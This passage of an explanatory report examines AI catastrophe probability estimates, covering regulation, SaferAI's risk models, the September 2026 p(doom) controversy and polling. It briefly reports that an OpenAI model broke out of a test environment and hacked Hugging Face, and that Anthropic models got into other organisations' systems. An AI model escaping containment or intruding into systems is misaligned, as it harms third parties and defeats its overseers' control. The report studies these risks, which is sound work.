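The European Union comes closest to requiring such estimates. Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls on them to model and estimate the largest risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define these methods and that experts disagree about what they are. A company could therefore answer with a grade such as "moderate" instead of a probability. SaferAI has a method to offer, so it has an interest in how regulators settle the question.

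California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those figures define how severe an event must be, but the law does not require companies to keep the probability of such an event below any stated level. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

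The frameworks mostly use words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. By contrast, American aviation rules require a failure that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

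The graders work at SaferAI and took their criteria from a scheme they consider ideal, so the low marks partly reflect their own preferences. The scores also describe the documents as of 2025. But companies have a good reason to stay vague, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, and a promise to keep a risk below one in 10,000 is easier to break than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

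### What reactor estimates had that AI models lack

Of the features that helped reactor estimates regain credibility, stated uncertainty is the one SaferAI's models handle best. The 1975 reactor team claimed its estimates were accurate within a factor of five either way, which critics thought far too confident. The top of SaferAI's ransomware range is about 200 times the bottom. The wider range is more honest, but a regulator who wanted to keep annual ransomware losses below $1 billion could not tell from it whether losses would exceed that limit.

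Engineers also regained trust in fault trees by using them to find the valve or pump that most needed fixing. SaferAI intends its models for the same purpose. The early results give defenders little general guidance, because none of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario. A company would have to examine each kind of attack separately, and for eight of the nine it would rely on an AI system's judgment about the weak point.

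Outside review has barely begun. SaferAI published its inputs and reasoning so that others could criticise them, and a specialist checked each baseline, but there has not yet been a review like that of the 1975 study, which a seven-member panel of critics and defenders examined. Workshop participants wanted independent evaluators and thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Some liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares many groups' models, though they noted that governments have pressed the IPCC to be cautious.

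Operating data is the largest gap. Engineers could test parts of a reactor tree using accident precursors drawn from thousands of reports that plants had filed. Nobody has a comparable collection for AI. New York's reporting rule may start one, and the workshop participants also suggested copying NASA's aviation reporting system, which was set up because companies hesitated to report problems directly to their regulator.

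Even without such a file, a few years of data can show that a model of a specific harm is wrong, which is not possible for an estimate for 2100. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, analysts should reconsider the model. A tenfold rise would probably be visible, but a doubling might not be, since one survey of ransomware victims found that the average payment had risen 2.6-fold in a single year and a later survey found that it had halved.

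## Public reaction: AI catastrophe estimates since 2023

Few people outside the field have heard of SaferAI's ransomware model. The public argues instead about the personal estimates that researchers and executives give in interviews and online posts. These figures circulated for three years with little effect on voters, until one set off a worldwide argument in September 2026.

### Warnings that few people acted on

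In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability, but by that December The New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic", a phrase Shendruk recalls.

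Early critics objected less to the estimates than to the attention given to AI catastrophe. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. By that rule, critics must show that extinction is extremely improbable, which they do not do by calling the risk "purely hypothetical", as The Washington Post did a week after the editorial.

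*Nature*'s editors feared that talk of extinction would crowd out attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as a benefit. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that worry. Because participants read only a few headlines in an online survey, the experiments cannot show how years of such coverage affect a legislature's agenda.

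The public also reacted little to the warnings. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and an international summit on AI safety that November. In various polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share hardly changed. To find a message that would win support for regulation, the team also tested several on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best.

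Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Because 25% expected extinction and did not name AI, only about 2% did both. That is roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction, compared with one in 18 of everyone else. Rounding could account for the difference, so people who said extinction was likely were apparently little more inclined than others to treat AI as a top issue.

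### What the researchers said in September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later acknowledged that its own models had got into other organisations' systems. People had these recent incidents in mind when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September.

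Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the decade is out. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low. He worried about later systems that could improve themselves, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for them. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also joined the discussion.

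| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI "could kill us all" | The end of the decade | None given |
| Hubinger, on his own belief | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly the next few years | None given |

By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

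Journalists soon mixed up the three statements. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three accurately but opened with a line about AI destroying humans "this decade", which was not Hubinger's deadline. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon and wrongly called him a safety researcher. The worst version was Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, although the article itself quoted both men correctly. Shendruk, one of the figure's sharpest critics, made the same mistake with the date.

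Nobody had said that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, but people who remember the headline may decide in 2031 that the forecast has failed. Critics similarly faulted *The Limits to Growth* for predicting a collapse in 2000, which it had not done.

Some reporters were more careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, not that it was fake. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, found an older remark in which Hubinger had put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two figures need not conflict, because existential risk usually includes disasters short of extinction and the older remark, as Wright quotes it, had no deadline.

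### A hunch with a percent sign

Several people who give such figures do not trust them much. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. But he told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he never knew how to put an exact number on p(doom).

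Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the number rests on the reputation of whoever gives it, and that combining many experts' numbers turns many baseless figures into one baseless figure. The second argument is too strong as a general rule, because averaging improved forecasts in the intelligence tournaments. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, and AI researchers may well make the same ones.

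In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) says that most people who hear "10%" from the leader of a science team assume it is based on expertise and evidence, though no field has a record of predicting extinctions. He wants researchers to explain the dangers without giving a number. Marks gave no number, and his readers cannot tell whether he meant 1% or 50%. Gold is right that people who hear only "10%" cannot tell how little evidence supports it, but giving a range and a sentence about where it came from would fix that better than leaving the number out.

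Other critics doubted the speakers' motives. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging might be "PR and marketing", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Wright saw some truth in this, because a company that describes its product as almost supernaturally powerful can present itself as the only one able to handle it safely. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had responded to such claims by saying that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Marketing doesn't explain Coxon's warnings well, since he was leaving the industry. It is harder to rule out as a motive for executives, who could benefit from the warnings even if they are sincere.

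The computer scientist Cal Newport made both complaints. In June he accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling". In September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he took the researchers at their word and concluded that they were admitting to recklessness. A person can reject the 10% estimate entirely and still want strict limits on AI. Newport does not think agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he wants companies to stop racing to strengthen systems that run for days unsupervised with hacking tools, and he suggests that Congress might act.

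Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what such forecasts are for. He says some predictions are small talk, some are bids for attention, and some build a reputation, as they did for Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes. Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone make a decision. In Harford's example, a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. He accepts that governments need to discuss how to prevent an AI catastrophe, but doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin.

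Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, moved in the other direction. In January 2025 his main argument against the danger was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) counts this among the objections that people think of first and that have well-known answers. He had since read about the Hugging Face hack and a book by two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. He stresses that he remains very uncertain and is not arguing for any particular probability, but he still uses arithmetic to argue for paying attention. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This figure depends on the 0.1, which is also a guess, but not on whether the total risk is 10% or 1%.

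These writers chose religious prophecy, economic forecasting, epidemiology and weather as precedents. None of them bases an argument on Vietnam, RAND or the 1975 reactor study. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions reactors, but only to observe that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from one. If past failures of official numbers had made people suspicious of new ones, critics of p(doom) would have good reason to cite those failures. The lack of such citations is only weak evidence against a long-lasting backlash, because people can absorb a suspicion without remembering its source.

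### What politicians did

Most of the politicians who called for action did so without judging whether the estimate was sound. Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to propose a treaty on superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Jones acknowledged that views ranged from fears for humanity to accusations of marketing hype, and added, "Either way, governments must now step in." Burnham accepted there were risks. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called senators to a briefing.

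On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* that President Trump had dismissed the warnings. His tone had softened by early November, when Reuters (November 2026), in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg (November 2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

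These remarks are about the danger and the cost of regulating it, not how people estimate probabilities. No long-range estimate had come true or failed between September and November, so he cannot have changed his tone in response to the forecasters' record.

### What the polls measured

Polls taken that month could show how many people feared AI and how many trusted the people issuing warnings, but they are less useful for finding out whether anyone believed the 10% estimate.

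The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll that Public First conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The firm asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". About half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

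Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 20,810 adults | 2023 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned |
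| Jain, 3,008 registered voters | May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% say likely |
| Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
| Public First for Politico, same sample | September 2026 | Whether AI leaders believe their own warnings | About half say yes |
| Quinnipiac, adults nationwide | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten survival | 73% concerned |
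| Quinnipiac, same sample | September 2026 | Trust in leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or none |

The 46% and 73% in the table come from differently worded questions, so they don't show a rise in fear. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially* threaten humanity. Wording makes a large difference to the answers. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

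Poll questions about policy also vary. Politico's poll contrasted a pause with continued development, and 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four choices: 30% wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

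People can fear AI without trusting the companies that build it. If 73% of Quinnipiac's sample feared for human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI's leaders, at least 47% must have been in both groups. Distrust of a company such as Anthropic may well add to the fear of what it builds. Trust also differs from belief in a speaker's sincerity, because someone can think a speaker is sincere but mistaken or irresponsible.

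None of these questions shows whether people accept a particular percentage. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's 10% figure could reasonably call the risk moderate or significant. People who call extinction "likely" presumably put the chance well above 10%, so they disagree with him too.

### Do the numbers persuade anyone?

AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, polled about 500 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The median first estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%, though people who clicked a button for a range gave lower estimates than people who typed a number.

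On average, the arguments raised people's estimates by only 1.3 percentage points. The least effective argument was that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, such as 5%. One reader of the results plausibly suggested that people who had started at 11% moved towards the experts' lower figure. If so, a modest expert estimate can reassure people who feared worse. AI Impacts calls the poll scrappy, and with about 45 people per argument, chance may have strongly affected the ranking. A deliberately irrelevant argument about AI and music production was among the three of the eleven that people found most compelling.

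*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who reacted to scripts as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, which most participants had not heard, and the danger seemed real to both groups.

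That suggests the conservatives distrusted the speakers more than they doubted the danger. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, such as by adding an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and it does not report how many people took part. In July people supported specific rules for AI whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and in August both liberals and conservatives were again receptive to such rules.

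Some audiences change their estimates substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk if advanced AI develops unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided discussion at the Harvard event. The 89 respondents had chosen to attend, and those who already knew the subject well changed their answers least.

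None of these studies randomly assigned people to read the same warning with or without a percentage. Researchers could do this cheaply, measuring fear, trust in the speaker and readers' own estimates separately. They could also add a third version that gives a range and explains where it came from. The experiment would test Gold's advice to drop the numbers.

### Is this a backlash?

No estimate of AI catastrophe has yet reached its deadline, so there is no failed forecast to start a backlash. The critics of September 2026 objected instead that the figure had no basis. The closest case of lost credibility spreading from one estimate to others is Shendruk's article, which rejects Hubinger's post and then the medians of the 2022 tournament. A handful of commentators share that view, which comes from a general objection to subjective probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor had already made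 in 2024.

Officials have shown no sign of a backlash either. No regulator has adopted a p(doom) estimate, so none can withdraw one as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the summary of its reactor study.

The best evidence on public opinion is a question that YouGov asked in both 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If three years of warnings had caused a backlash, concern should have fallen in at least one group.

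Other surveys also suggest that this is ordinary political disagreement. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, under President Biden, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under President Trump, Republicans were the more confident party. Trust in government has long shifted in the same way when the presidency changes parties. Party loyalty does not explain everything, however, since 60% of Trump's voters told Public First that the risk was at least moderate, in a poll under way when he called such fears a hoax.

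Three signs would distinguish a backlash against AI catastrophe estimates from a partisan dispute. A backlash should follow an event that discredits a particular estimate, such as a predicted date passing without a catastrophe, rather than an election. It should appear among people who had believed the estimate, whichever party they support. It should also lower their confidence in similar estimates from other people, including those for pandemics or nuclear war. A pollster could check this by asking the same people about several such estimates now and again after the first well-known deadline.
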